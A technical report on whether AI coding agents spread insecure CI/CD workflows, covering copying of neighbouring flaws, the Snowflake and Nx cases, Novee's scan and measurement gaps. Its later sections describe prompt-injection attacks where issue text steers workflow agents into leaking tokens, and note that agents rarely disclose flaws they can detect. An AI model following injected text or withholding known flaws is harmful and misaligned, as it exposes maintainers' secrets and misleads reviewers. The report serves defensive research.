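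The second experiment was closer to ordinary maintenance. The researchers took 20 places in five widely used C and C++ projects where there had once been a memory-safety bug, which lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't. They removed the code at each place and had the agent rewrite it from a short description. Each project had similar code elsewhere, which the researchers edited by hand to make two versions of the repository, one where that code included the check that prevents the bug and one where it didn't. They then used an input known to trigger the original bug to test whether the agent had recreated it.

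| Experiment | Comparison | Average difference in correct and secure results |
|---|---|---|
| Web services | Insecure neighbours against none | 3.4 points lower |
| Web services | Secure neighbours against none | 4.4 points higher |
| Web services | Insecure neighbours against secure ones | 7.8 points lower |
| C/C++ projects | Insecure similar code against secure | 35.4 points lower |

Every agent did worse with insecure code around it. In the web services experiment, which used three agents, the drop compared with having no neighbouring code ranged from 2.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. In the C/C++ experiment, which added Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the gap between secure and insecure surrounding code ranged from 25 to 49 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the widest gap, writing secure code in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it wasn't.

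The paper's two headline figures, 3.4 and 35.4, measure different things. The C/C++ tasks can't be done without the surrounding project, so there was no empty repository to compare with, and the 35.4 is instead the difference between good and bad surrounding code. The matching figure for web services is 7.8. The 20 C/C++ tasks were also not a random sample. Sun and colleagues started with 1,507 known bugs, kept only those with a one-function fix and similar code elsewhere, and picked the 20 from about 50 that they reviewed by hand. The large effect therefore applies to cases where there is similar code nearby to copy.

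The agents mostly copied flaws that fitted the task. Neighbours whose weaknesses couldn't arise in the new service made little difference, and the small changes went in no consistent direction. More neighbours had a larger effect, at least when the agent was told to follow the existing style.

Sun and colleagues then asked three of the agents two questions about the flawed C/C++ code they had written, each in a separate copy of the conversation. When asked whether the code contained any bugs, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. This shows that they could find the flaw when told to look, but not that they knew about it while writing. When asked why they had written the code that way, they pointed to similar vulnerable code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases. These explanations are not strong evidence on their own, since a model can make up a plausible reason afterwards,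 but the experiment supports them because changing the other code changed the result.

An older, preliminary trial by Zhang and colleagues on 160 workflows points the same way. When they simply asked GPT-3.5 whether a workflow contained an injection flaw, its F1 score, which combines how many flaws a model finds with how many of its alarms are right, stayed below 12 out of 100. The score rose to about 80 when the question included a hint. In 2024 there was a gap between what a model could detect and what it did unprompted, and according to measurements by Sun and colleagues, the gap remains.

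Instructions changed the size of the C/C++ gap but did not close it. The gap widened to between 39 and 55 points when the researchers told agents to follow the repository's style, and shrank to between 11 and 32 when they told agents to be careful with existing code or to follow good security practice. In the web services experiment, the warning about existing code also reduced what agents gained from secure neighbours. Agents given that warning seem to have relied less on all neighbours, whether secure or insecure.

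### How far the copying result applies to workflows

Sun and colleagues did not test workflow files, and there are reasons to expect both more copying there and less.

A repository's workflows are all in one folder, and the median repository in the data of Rostami Mazrae and colleagues has three of them. An agent adding a fourth will probably open the others to learn how the project installs its dependencies and which versions it tests. A flaw in those files will also nearly always fit the new task, because every job gets a token and almost every workflow calls an action. The agent can therefore copy `write-all` permissions or movable tags from an existing workflow into almost any new one.

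However, an agent can write a good test workflow without reading any other workflow, so the job resembles the web services experiment, where the effect was small, more than the C/C++ one. The web services tests covered command injection, the closest relative of script injection in a workflow, but the three classes of flaw that spread most were poorly protected credentials, access to files outside the permitted folder, and cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs code supplied by an attacker. If the effect carries over to workflows at all, a first guess is a few points for script injection and perhaps more for permissions and pinning, where the agent can copy a whole line from a neighbouring workflow. Nobody has measured either effect.

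In the experiments, a given piece of new code was equally safe whichever neighbours it had, but the danger of a line in a workflow depends on the trigger. A step that prints a branch name may be fairly harmless in a `pull_request` workflow, and an agent could copy it into one that runs on `pull_request_target`, where it is more dangerous. The original workflow would not count as badly insecure, and a scanner that takes triggers into account might never have flagged it.

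More encouragingly, secure neighbouring code also made new code more secure, even though nobody told the agents to imitate it. If a repository's three workflows all state narrow permissions, an agent may well write a fourth that does too.

### Removing a safeguard

An agent can also make a secure workflow insecure by editing it. People usually cite the Snowflake workflow that Wiz's testing agent exploited in June 2026. That case clearly shows how a workflow can lose a safeguard, but it is a poor example of an agent removing one.

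The workflow belonged to the repository for Snowflake's .NET connector. It created a ticket in Jira, an issue tracker, whenever somebody opened an issue on GitHub, so it held a Jira password and had to handle a title written by a stranger. The original version did this correctly. In simplified form:

```yaml
# Safe: before the change, and again after the repair
- env:
    ISSUE_TITLE: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
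  run: jq -n --arg title "$ISSUE_TITLE" ...
```

```yaml
# Unsafe: live from 18 to 23 June 2026
- run: TITLE=$(echo '${{ github.event.issue.title }}' | sed ...)
```

The safe version passes the title to `jq`, a program for building structured data, through an environment variable. The new version pastes the title into the command and then uses `sed`, a text-editing program, to neutralise any quotation marks, which is too late for the reason given in the previous section.

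The workflow also had a condition that looked like an access check but let everyone through. It continued only if the pull request's author was not a particular bot. But the workflow ran on issue events, which have no pull request, so GitHub treated the author as empty and the condition was always true. Even if the condition had worked as written, it would have blocked only that bot.

A reviewer skimming the change would have seen a condition and a line of escaping, which both suggest that someone had considered hostile input. According to Wiz, GitHub's own security scan also covered the file and did not flag it. Snowflake fixed the problem by restoring the old pattern. The next day, it replaced the Jira password, which Wiz had used to read projects on engineering, security compliance and reported bugs.

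Wiz withdrew its claim that Copilot Autofix wrote the unsafe lines, which GitHub attributes to a Snowflake engineer. Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, conceded in ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw* that looking at a pull request's co-authors is "not enough" to tell who wrote what. The unsafe commit dates from 25 August 2025, according to The Next Web, almost ten months before the project merged it. GitHub had published a warning about this pattern the month before the commit.

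In this case, then, a person apparently removed the safeguard. SC Media (2026) reported Wiz's initial reasoning that AI assistants often lack information about why a project chose a particular pattern. The worry is reasonable, because an environment variable that exists only to keep the shell from reading a title as code looks like a needless extra step, and an agent asked to tidy the file could easily remove it. But an engineer new to the file is in the same position, and no published case seems to confirm that an agent made such an edit. For now, this is the weakest of the three explanations for why agents write insecure workflows.

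If it does happen, it would add to the copying problem. Between 18 and 23 June, the repository's example of how to handle an issue title was bad, and an agent writing another issue workflow that week would have found it.

### People make the same mistakes, and approve them

People wrote these flaws for years before agents existed, and a person usually approves the merge. If agents only repeat what people do, they mostly add volume to the problem. Snowflake makes this objection to blaming agents rather hard to dismiss.

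The studies here don't show whether agents leave out security checks more often than people do, because none of them gave people and agents the same tasks. Sun and colleagues tested no human programmers. People also imitate the code around them, as most projects ask them to, and it's quite possible that a hurried developer would have left out the same check in the same place.

DryRun Security, which sells AI code review, ran a test that critics of coding agents often quote, and it has the same limitation. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes how the company had three agents build a web app for tracking children's allergies and a browser racing game, feature by feature. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now superseded. Of 30 pull requests, 26 contained at least one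 vulnerability. The 38 scans reported 143 issues, though more than one scan may have reported the same flaw.

The numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how a human team would have done from the same product descriptions, which contained no security requirements. DryRun also used its own product for the scanning, so it had a commercial interest in a high count. The final scans are less dramatic than the headline, as Codex finished the web app with eight issues, one fewer than the starting code had.

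The agents made mistakes in the same places. All three wrote code to limit how often a user can send requests, but none connected it to the application. All three also left the game's live connection open to users who hadn't logged in, although they had written a working login check for the rest of the game. The game's starting code had no known issues, so the agents can't have copied these flaws from it.

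A shared tendency like this could set agents apart from people even if both make mistakes at the same rate, because thousands of projects may use the same model, whereas individual developers have their own blind spots. DryRun's result is consistent with this but is weak evidence for it, because all three agents had the same assignment, which probably explains some of the agreement. Many of the issues went back to early design choices, and a group of people working from the same brief might have made several of them too. The result also concerns application code rather than workflows. Forgetting to connect a login check is only loosely analogous to forgetting a `permissions` line, in that the software runs normally without either.

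Direct comparisons of agents with people have produced conflicting results. *Not All Agents Are Equal*, discussed earlier, found fewer hard-coded passwords in agents' pull requests than in people's. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, reported in 2026 that commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate, according to SC Media. The two comparisons covered different agents and periods, and a baseline drawn from all commits may include quite different kinds of projects and programmers from those behind the Claude Code commits. Neither comparison provides much evidence about whether agents or people write worse workflows.

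In at least one real case, people approved an insecure workflow that an agent probably wrote. In August 2025 attackers stole the publishing token of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects. In its post-mortem, Nx traced the theft to a small workflow that checked pull request titles. The workflow ran on `pull_request_target` and was open to script injection through the title. The consultancy Xebia pointed out that the workflow seemed to be AI-generated, because it came with the line "Generated with Claude Code", and that none of the people involved had been aware of the danger. Such a label is better evidence than a co-author line left over from a merge, but it also doesn't establish who wrote each line or what the developer had asked for.

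The team's own advisory, which is also in the OSV vulnerability database, explains how the flaw got past human reviewers. Their mistake came less from carelessness than from not knowing that this trigger provides a token with write access to the repository, because they had missed the warning about it. When somebody reported the injection flaw, they understood that an outsider could run commands but not how that could expose any secrets, because the title check had none.

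Ditty and colleagues cite a survey of 90 developers by Saroar and colleagues, in which about 61% said they often had difficulty writing workflows. People who find workflows hard to write are the most likely to hand the job to an agent, and they then have to judge the result. Even when a person approves the merge, that approval may be a weaker check on a workflow than on code in a language the reviewer writes every day.

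The agent could make up for some of this by saying what it was unsure of, but agents rarely did so in Sun and colleagues' C/C++ experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the possible flaw in its closing message in 11.8% of the cases where its code was vulnerable, and Claude Opus 5 did in 5.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did, although GPT-6 Astra identified the flaw in about three quarters of cases when asked to review its own code.

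## How fast the flaws spread, and what has been measured

For its June 2026 "Cordyceps" warning, Novee used AI agents to scan about 30,000 open-source repositories that it considered high-impact. The scan flagged 654 (about 2.2%), and Novee confirmed that an outsider could fully exploit more than 300 (about 1%). Novee also claimed that coding agents are multiplying such flaws across millions of repositories, but the scan did not measure that.

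### What Novee's scan counted

Hackread's *‘Cordyceps’ CI/CD Flaw Exposes Microsoft, Google, Apache Repos to Pipeline Hijacking* describes some of the confirmed cases. In the repository for Azure Sentinel, Microsoft's security monitoring service, a comment on a pull request could run code and steal a key that never expired. In Google's sample projects for its Agent Development Kit, a stranger could become the owner of the linked cloud project with one pull request. Novee also found exploitable workflows in Apache's Doris database, Cloudflare's developer tools and the Python Software Foundation's code formatter Black, which has about 130 million downloads a month. The projects have since fixed all of these.

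The figure of 300 is probably too low for the repositories Novee examined. According to SecurityWeek, the firm identified an exploit pattern and then searched for it, so the scan would have missed other kinds of flaws. Novee confirmed a little under half of the repositories it flagged. The rest may include both false alarms and real flaws that nobody managed to exploit.

The percentages from Novee's sample don't apply to GitHub as a whole, because Novee chose those repositories for being unusual. Prominent projects have more automation than a student's homework repository, so more can go wrong, but they also have more people checking it. At a rate of 1%, there would have to be a hundred million repositories like those in the sample for a million to be exploitable.

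The scan also can't show growth, because Novee ran it only once. Neither Hackread nor SecurityWeek reports who wrote any of the flawed files. Elad Meged, the Novee engineer behind the report, wrote that agents "reproduce the same insecure patterns over and over" and that the mistakes "can compound across millions of repositories". SecurityWeek's article presents this possibility as something that has already happened.

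Novee could test part of its claim with the cases it already has. Git, which stores a repository's history, records when each line was added to a file and under whose name. If most of the 300 flaws date from before 2025, when coding agents came into wide use, agents can't have written most of them. If most are newer, the claim would be worth pursuing, though still unproven.

### What a measurement would need

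Suppose that in some period agents propose N changes to workflows, that projects merge a share m of them, and that a share f of the merged changes add a flaw. The number of flawed changes that reach the projects is then

```
F = N × m × f
```

To find out whether agents make things worse than people would, somebody has to work out the same product for people and compare the two:

```
F(agents) / F(people) = N(agents)/N(people) × m(agents)/m(people) × f(agents)/f(people)
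```

Novee's claim that agents write configuration fast concerns the first ratio, and its claim that they repeat insecure patterns concerns the last. The share f must be measured on merged changes, not all proposed ones, because reviewers may reject flawed changes more often than sound ones.

Ghaleb's January 2026 study provides m for agents and part of N. It uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Agents changed YAML files in 8,031 of these pull requests, across 1,605 repositories. Ghaleb used file names to identify which of those files belonged to any of 24 CI/CD services. Projects merged 1,615 (67.77%) of the 2,383 pull requests with such a file.

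Ghaleb did not check the files for security flaws, so the study has no value for f. The table uses three assumed values of f to show the results for 1,000 such pull requests, of which projects would merge about 678.

| Assumed share that add a flaw | Flawed changes merged |
|---|---|
| 2% | 14 |
| 5% | 34 |
| 10% | 68 |

The same arithmetic gives a rough check on "millions of repositories". GitHub reported 17 million agent pull requests for June 2026. If one in fourteen changed a CI/CD file, as in Ghaleb's data, and projects merged 67.77% of those, about 820,000 such changes would be merged every month. About 16,000 of them would add a flaw if f is 2%, and about 82,000 if f is 10%. Even if every flaw landed in a different repository, agents would need about five years to reach a million repositories at 2%, and about one year at 10%.

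This estimate is crude because the AIDev sample leans towards popular projects, and nobody knows whether the one-in-fourteen figure holds for the rest. It also depends heavily on what counts as a flaw. If calling an action by a movable tag counts, f could easily be above a half, and agents would add flaws to more than a million repositories within three months. Novee's number is therefore plausible for minor weaknesses, which are also very common in workflows that people write. But the scan was about flaws that a stranger can exploit, and for those, "millions" by June 2026 looks much too high.

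The formula doesn't account for repositories that receive several flawed changes or for workflows that are later removed. In Ghaleb's data, ten projects accounted for about a third of all YAML file changes. In one of them, the data company Airbyte's main repository, 109 agent pull requests touched 810 different YAML files. Rostami Mazrae and colleagues counted 236,775 new workflow files and 68,083 removals. Of the removed files, 29% had lasted less than a month, so about one new workflow in twelve was gone within a month of its creation. A flawed workflow that survives can stay unchanged for a long time, since the average gap between edits was 159 days.

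### How many changes agents propose, and how many get in

The best data on the growth of N come from infrastructure as code, which is configuration files that describe servers, networks and access rights for a tool to set up automatically. Like a workflow, such a file can grant too much access in one line. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, collected 349,156 pull requests that changed these files between January 2025 and May 2026. Agents opened fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 and 8,057 of about 35,400 in May 2026. The number opened by people grew moderately.

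Over the whole 17 months, people opened about five times as many of these pull requests as agents did. Leaving aside merge rates, agents would have added as many flawed changes as people only if the share of their pull requests with flaws was more than five times as high. By May 2026, that share would have needed to be at most about 3.4 times as high. This is an upper limit because it counts automated update tools such as Dependabot along with people. The gap was clearly narrowing, but agents could not yet have been the main source of flaws in this kind of file unless their changes were flawed much more often than people's.

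There is less evidence for workflows. Rostami Mazrae and colleagues found no conclusive effect of AI tools when they compared workflow histories from before Copilot's launch in June 2021 with histories from the last 695 days of their data. They measured how often people and tools edited each workflow and whether the edits came in bursts. If agents had doubled the number of new workflows without changing how each one was edited, the comparison would not have detected it. The later period also begins in autumn 2023, so most of it predates the agents that became common in 2025.

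In the same data, the weekly number of new workflow files stayed fairly stable over the years, with no obvious jump by August 2025. But these were popular, active repositories, and most had probably had their workflows for years. The data wouldn't include CI that an agent added to a new project.

Merge rates depend on how a tool works. In Ghaleb's data, projects merged 77.01% of Codex's pull requests with CI/CD changes and 58.67% of Copilot's. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust this comparison. Codex lets the developer go through several versions in private before opening a pull request, whereas Copilot opens a draft early and works on it in public. According to one tracking site in October 2025, projects had merged 86.6% of all Codex pull requests and 63.2% of Copilot's, but Copilot's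 rate was 93.1% when drafts were excluded.

Merge rates also depend on who opens the pull request. Barrak and colleagues distinguish "disclosed" agents, which open pull requests under their own account or with a visible signature, from "silent" ones, whose traces appear only in the commits of a pull request opened by someone else, usually a developer. Projects merged 76.3% of pull requests from disclosed agents, 78.9% of those from people and 87.4% of those with silent agents. For Copilot, the rate was 70.3% when it opened the pull request and 86.6% when a developer pushed its commits. Developers may have filtered out the bad changes first, or reviewers may trust a colleague's name more.

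Silent agents have a high merge rate partly because developers use them most in projects that merge nearly everything. Within the same repository, silent agents' pull requests were merged 4.0 percentage points less often than people's, and disclosed agents' 10.4 points less often. The AIDev dataset mainly captures disclosed contributions, so Ghaleb's 67.77% merge rate may well be too low for agents' workflow changes in general.

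Pipeline changes also take longer to merge. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026), which covers 26,999 pull requests, reports that agents' pull requests waited about 3.8 times as long when they combined application code with CI/CD configuration. Closer review doesn't seem to be the cause, since automation scripts, not CI/CD files, went through the most rounds of human review. The delay slows the arrival of flawed workflows but reduces their number only if someone uses the time to check them.

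Build results can't supply the missing f either, and they vary widely between studies. *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (Shah, Habib and colleagues, 2026), which also started from AIDev, found that 93.28% of the workflow runs triggered by Copilot's pull requests succeeded. Ghaleb's figure for Copilot is 74.75% where the pull request changed a workflow and 68.77% where it did not. Different filtering probably accounts for some of the gap. For instance, Shah and colleagues dropped every run that had neither succeeded nor failed, while Ghaleb kept cancelled runs. The Shah study's figure for Claude, 64.86%, rests on only 37 runs. GitHub logs whether a run succeeded, yet the two studies' Copilot figures are about 20 points apart, and nobody logs security flaws at all.

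### How often people got it wrong before

A figure for agents would mean little without a comparable one for people, which should come from the years before coding agents. Several figures for those years have been published, but they differ widely.

Benedetti, Verderame and Merlo (2022) ran their own scanner on 50 open-source projects and reported 24,905 security issues, an average of about 500 per project, in *Automatic Security Assessment of GitHub Actions Workflows*. *Beyond the YAML File* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 99.8% of workflows had more permissions than they needed and 23.7% could be made to run an outsider's code through a pull request. It also cites a finding that fewer than 3% of repositories refer to actions by commit hash.

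| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Argus dataset, collected in 2022 | Workflow files with a vulnerability confirmed by hand | 0.3% |
| Study cited in *Beyond the YAML File* | Workflows exploitable through a pull request | 23.7% |
| Study cited in *Beyond the YAML File* | Workflows with excessive permissions | 99.8% |
| Benedetti and colleagues | Security issues in 50 projects | About 500 per project |
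| Novee, 2026 | Repositories with a confirmed exploit | About 1% |

These numbers can all be right because they measure different things. An average of 500 issues per project is only possible if the scanner reports many small and repeated ones. The 23.7% is hard to reconcile with the results of Argus and Novee if "exploitable" means that an outsider could steal something. An ordinary `pull_request` workflow runs a contributor's code by design, so a broader definition would include many harmless test jobs.

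The 99.8% figure has a different problem because it predates a change in GitHub's default settings. The study counted workflows that ran with the old read-and-write default token, which new repositories no longer get. A new workflow with no `permissions` lines is therefore much less likely to be over-privileged now than in 2022, whoever wrote it. Comparing agents' workflows from 2026 with that figure would credit agents for the effect of GitHub's change.

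The comparison has to cover people and agents over the same period, preferably in the same repositories, and use the same scanner and rules for both.

### Comparisons of agents with people

Nobody seems to have made that comparison for workflow files, but Barrak and colleagues made a similar one for infrastructure code. They paired each agent pull request that changed files for Terraform, the most common infrastructure tool, with the human pull request closest in time from the same repository. For the 2,645 pairs involving Amazon's cloud, they checked the configuration before and after each change. Agents introduced at least one "smell" in 10.4% of their pull requests, and people did in 10.3%. The odds ratio was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.25, so a large difference either way is unlikely.

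These smells involve waste, such as oversized servers or logs that nobody deletes, rather than security flaws. The result is still informative because a test run doesn't catch these mistakes, just as it doesn't catch a missing `permissions` line. Agents' pull requests were about four times the size of people's, but agents introduced slightly fewer smells per configuration directory they touched (0.055 against 0.064).

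The same study has one result about security. A language model judged whether each change gave somebody more access than before, and the researchers corrected the totals with a human audit. About 14.2% of silent agents' pull requests broadened permissions, compared with 9.8% of people's and 9.5% of disclosed agents'. Barrak and colleagues don't regard the difference as established, because the uncertainty from labelling errors is too large. Broader permissions are also not always a mistake, since an agent that adds a new service has to give it some access.

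For code in general, the estimates point in opposite directions. *Not All Agents Are Equal* put the odds of a security smell in agent-written code at 0.63 times the human level. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents, used the code scanner Semgrep to detect vulnerabilities. It found that "vibe-coded" commits, which developers leave almost entirely to the agent, introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of commits people wrote alone and 3.2 times the rate of commits written jointly by a person and an agent. The rate for joint commits was therefore only about a fifth higher than for purely human ones.

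This last detail may explain some of the disagreement. *Not All Agents Are Equal* used pull requests, which have usually had some human attention before they appear, unlike commits from sessions in which the developer barely looked at the code. If that is right, f for workflows depends as much on the developer's involvement as on the agent. A developer who asks for CI in a two-word prompt is close to vibe coding.

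The two results also show how much is at stake in the missing ratio. If people add a flaw in 5% of their workflow changes, agents would do so in roughly 3% on the first estimate and 19% on the second. (The 5% is an assumption.)

Novee's other point, that agents make the same mistakes repeatedly, has some support outside workflows. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' patches meant to improve security often contained the same few weaknesses: inefficient regular expressions (search patterns that can hang a program), injection flaws and path traversal, which lets an outsider reach files they shouldn't. Projects merged many of these patches anyway. The study didn't directly compare the patches with people's fixes, so it doesn't show that people's mistakes are any more varied.

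The missing measurement would not be hard to make. Ghaleb's 1,615 merged pull requests are public, and a scanner could compare the workflows before and after each one. That sample is large enough to distinguish a flaw share of 2% from one of 10%, but slightly too small to distinguish 2% for agents from 3% for an equally large group of people. A fair comparison would need a few thousand changes from each group and a reliable way to tell agents' changes from people's.

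### Recognising an agent's work

Researchers identify agents by the traces they leave, which Robbes and colleagues catalogued for several dozen tools. An agent may open a pull request from its own account or name itself as co-author at the end of a commit message. Some use a recognisable branch prefix, such as `codex/`, or label the pull request. Others leave only a settings folder or a file of project instructions for the agent, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. In October 2025, a simple GitHub search found about 2.7 million commits with Claude Code's co-author address and 2.1 million matches for Codex's branch prefix.

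A co-author line naming an agent is tied to one commit, but not to particular lines in it. An instruction file shows that somebody set up an agent in the project at some point, but not who wrote a given workflow. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kinds of traces to look for agents in the commits behind published security advisories, and calls them observable evidence of participation, a suitably modest term.

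All of these traces are voluntary. Claude Code signs its commits by default, but a setting turns the signature off, and Robbes and colleagues found instruction files that forbid the agent to sign. Many developers commit an agent's edits themselves, which leaves no mark. More than 40% of the projects with some sign of agent use had none in their commits. An estimated 20% of the projects with instruction or settings files had Git set to leave all of them out of the repository. Some tools are also missing from whole categories of evidence. Claude Code's workflow did not include pull requests until the end of September 2025, so datasets of pull requests up to then contain little of its work.

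In Barrak and colleagues' data, silent-agent pull requests outnumbered disclosed ones by 2.6 to 1, so a study that checked only the pull requests and not their commits would miss about 72% of the agent pull requests they found. Disclosed pull requests levelled off at 700 to 1,300 a month after June 2025, while silent ones kept growing. The full undercount is larger, because these figures leave out agent work that left no trace.

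Agent pull requests that go undetected are counted as human. In the same data, about one in eight pull requests that looked human, after the researchers had removed automated update tools, contained traces of an agent. If agents added a flaw in 10% of their changes and people in 5%, this mixing would raise the apparent human rate to 5.6%, and agents would look about 1.8 times as bad instead of twice as bad. That error is tolerable, but the one-in-eight figure is an average over 17 months in which agent use grew steeply, so it is too low for recent data, and the comparison becomes less useful as more agent changes are counted as human. The comparison could also be biased for or against agents, because developers who hide an agent's involvement may use it more or less carefully than others.

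A person's work can also be wrongly credited to an agent. In the Snowflake case, the merged commit that introduced the flaw carried Copilot's co-author line, but GitHub attributes the unsafe lines to a Snowflake engineer. This can happen in any project that combines a pull request's commits when merging them. In a count of flaws, this error is worse than a missed commit because it attributes a particular vulnerability to a tool that did not write it. Checking each flawed line against the original, pre-merge commits avoids the problem but is slow.

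### Two counts from outside CI/CD

Two counts of AI-related security problems in other kinds of files give some idea of how a shared tool can spread a mistake.

The Vibe Security Radar, run by researchers at Georgia Tech, tracks published vulnerabilities linked to AI-written code. It recorded about 18 in seven months of 2025 and 56 in the first quarter of 2026, so the monthly rate rose roughly sevenfold, from between two and three to almost nineteen. This rise is consistent with AI-written code becoming more dangerous, as people who cite these numbers argue, but also with it staying the same or getting safer, because agents' infrastructure pull requests grew from under 100 to over 8,000 a month in about a year.

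The Radar's figures lag behind events because it can list a vulnerability only after somebody has found it, published it and connected it to an AI tool. More people may be looking for that connection than a year ago. The list must also be far from complete, since 56 cases are very few compared with the number of agents' pull requests. Insecure workflows are especially likely to be missing, since projects often repair them without publishing an advisory. This is because an advisory normally warns people who have installed a faulty version of some software, and nobody installs another project's workflow.

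The other count is closer to Novee's argument. The security company Apiiro searched for settings files that Claude Code had left in public repositories and found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 of them. Claude Code puts the same kind of file in the same place for every user, and anyone who commits the file without checking it publishes whatever it contains, so developers working on unrelated projects made the same mistake.

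Apiiro's figure is a count of repositories, not a rate. Robbes and colleagues found about 141,000 matches for Claude Code's settings folder in October 2025, but dividing one number by the other would not give a useful rate. The matches are files, many repositories contain several, and the two searches differ in date and method. People also committed password files by accident long before coding agents existed.

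The settings file is only partly comparable to a workflow, because it is part of how the product is built. Every installation creates it in much the same way, so the exposure is easy to search for, and the vendor could prevent new cases by changing where the file goes or what it stores. The model writes each workflow, however, and the result varies with the request and the code already in the repository. Two projects that ask the same agent for CI may get different triggers and permissions, and one of the workflows may be safe. Researchers could test whether the workflows are similar enough for a single mistake to recur across many repositories by sending the same request to the same agent in a few hundred of them.

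## Copied workflows that run an AI agent

Researchers have found the same flawed workflow file, which runs an AI model as one of its steps, in dozens of repositories. It spread because maintainers who want a model to sort or summarise new issues usually copy the example published by the company behind the tool. One of GitHub's own examples was open to script injection until late February 2026.

### A template and its copies

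The example, `summary.yml`, belongs to GitHub's official collection of workflow templates. It starts whenever somebody opens an issue, sends the title and body to a language model, and posts the model's summary as a comment. This is the posting step before and after GitHub repaired it, without the parts that supply the token and the issue number:

```yaml
# Vulnerable
- env:
    RESPONSE: ${{ steps.inference.outputs.response }}
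  run: gh issue comment ... --body '${{ steps.inference.outputs.response }}'
```

```yaml
# Corrected
- env:
    RESPONSE: ${{ steps.inference.outputs.response }}
  run: gh issue comment ... --body "$RESPONSE"
```

In the old version, GitHub pasted the summary into the command before the shell started, just as it pastes in an issue title. Even a harmless summary containing the word "doesn't" would have broken the command, because the apostrophe would have ended the quotation. A stranger who influenced the wording of the summary could have tried to add commands, in a job whose token could write to the project's issues. The template already stored the summary safely in `RESPONSE`, but the command didn't use that copy.

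Repairing the original did not change existing copies, which are not linked to it, so someone has to fix each one separately. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found 93 workflows that still contained the old version.

They also found more than 100 workflows that had adopted Google's example for sorting issues with its Gemini model, or a close variant of it. That example had a milder flaw. Gemini returned a list of issue numbers with labels, and a script applied them. The workflow checked the labels but not whether the numbers matched the issues it had sent to Gemini, so a stranger could open an issue that changed the labels on someone else's. Google updated the example after the researchers reported the flaw.

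Instead of copying a workflow, a maintainer can describe the task in plain English and have a newer tool, GitHub Agentic Workflows, compile the description into an ordinary workflow file. GitHub made the tool generally available on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). Projects that use it share a compiler, so a flaw in the compiler's output would presumably appear in all of them. But GitHub could fix the compiler once, and each project would only have to compile its description again.

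### Why an outsider's text is dangerous in a prompt

An environment variable keeps a stranger's text separate from a shell command, but a language model receives the maintainer's instructions and the stranger's issue as one text, and it may follow an instruction in the issue. Prompt injection means placing text where an AI system will read it, in order to change what the system does. Some maintainers add a line to the prompt telling the model to ignore such attempts. Wang and colleagues do not count this as a safeguard, because the model reads the warning alongside the attack.

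*PromptPwnd*, which Daelman wrote for the security firm Aikido in December 2025, was an early account of the problem in CI/CD. One of the affected workflows was in Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent. That workflow passed the issue's title and body through environment variables, which is the right way to prevent script injection, but it was still vulnerable. The agent had access to an API key, a cloud token and a `GITHUB_TOKEN` that could write to issues and pull requests. It also had commands for editing issues, so it could publish those secrets in a public issue. Aikido demonstrated this on a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days.

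A model without tools can only return text, which is harmless until a later step uses it. In the `summary.yml` template, the next step ran the model's answer through a shell, so an attack could work without the model misusing any tool. Wang and colleagues therefore look for two kinds of path, one where an outsider's text reaches an agent that can act on it and one where the text influences a model's answer that a later script uses.

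The danger also depends on who can start the workflow. By default, the actions for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do not run if the person who triggered them lacks write access to the repository. Each has a setting that lets anyone trigger it, and a public project that wants an agent to sort strangers' issues has a reason to turn it on. Daelman reported that in Aikido's tests, an attacker who could trigger Claude's action with this setting on could almost always leak a privileged `GITHUB_TOKEN`. This worked even when the workflow left the issue out of the prompt, because Claude could fetch the text with its own tools.

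### Safeguards in public workflows

The GHAgentCI dataset, published in November 2026, has the broadest figures on how projects set up these workflows. Ogenrwot and colleagues selected 196,938 active repositories without regard to whether they used agents, then searched the history of every workflow file for signs of an agent, such as a step that calls Claude's action or a shell command that starts Codex. They found a past or present agentic workflow in 6,345 repositories, about 3.2%.

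The share was 7.9% among repositories less than a year old and 2.6% among older ones. Adding an agent may be easier in a new project, which has no existing pipeline to work around. But the young repositories in the sample probably aren't typical of new projects. The sample includes only projects with at least 300 commits, so those less than a year old are unusually busy, and coding agents may have written many of their commits. Older repositories account for roughly 70% of the total because the sample contains about seven times as many of them.

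Two of the researchers checked the detection by inspecting 576 sampled traces by hand. They confirmed 96.1% of the matches on dedicated actions (ones made to run an agent) but only 81.9% of those on shell commands, some of which installed an agent or mentioned its name without running it.

The latest snapshot of the repositories contained 9,265 agentic workflows. Of those that start on an issue or comment, 85% restrict who can trigger them, but only 19% state token permissions, and 24% of the dedicated actions they call are pinned. Maintainers seem to have thought much more about who can trigger these workflows than about what an intruder could do with them. GitHub's read-only default does not let an agent post a comment or add a label, so a workflow that does either without stating permissions probably relies on broader repository settings or another credential.

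Workflows that run on a schedule or by hand show the opposite pattern, with more attention to permissions and pinning and less to who can start them. This is partly reasonable because strangers can't start a scheduled workflow, but they can still write text that it reads. Google's flawed example ran on a schedule and collected issues that strangers had written.

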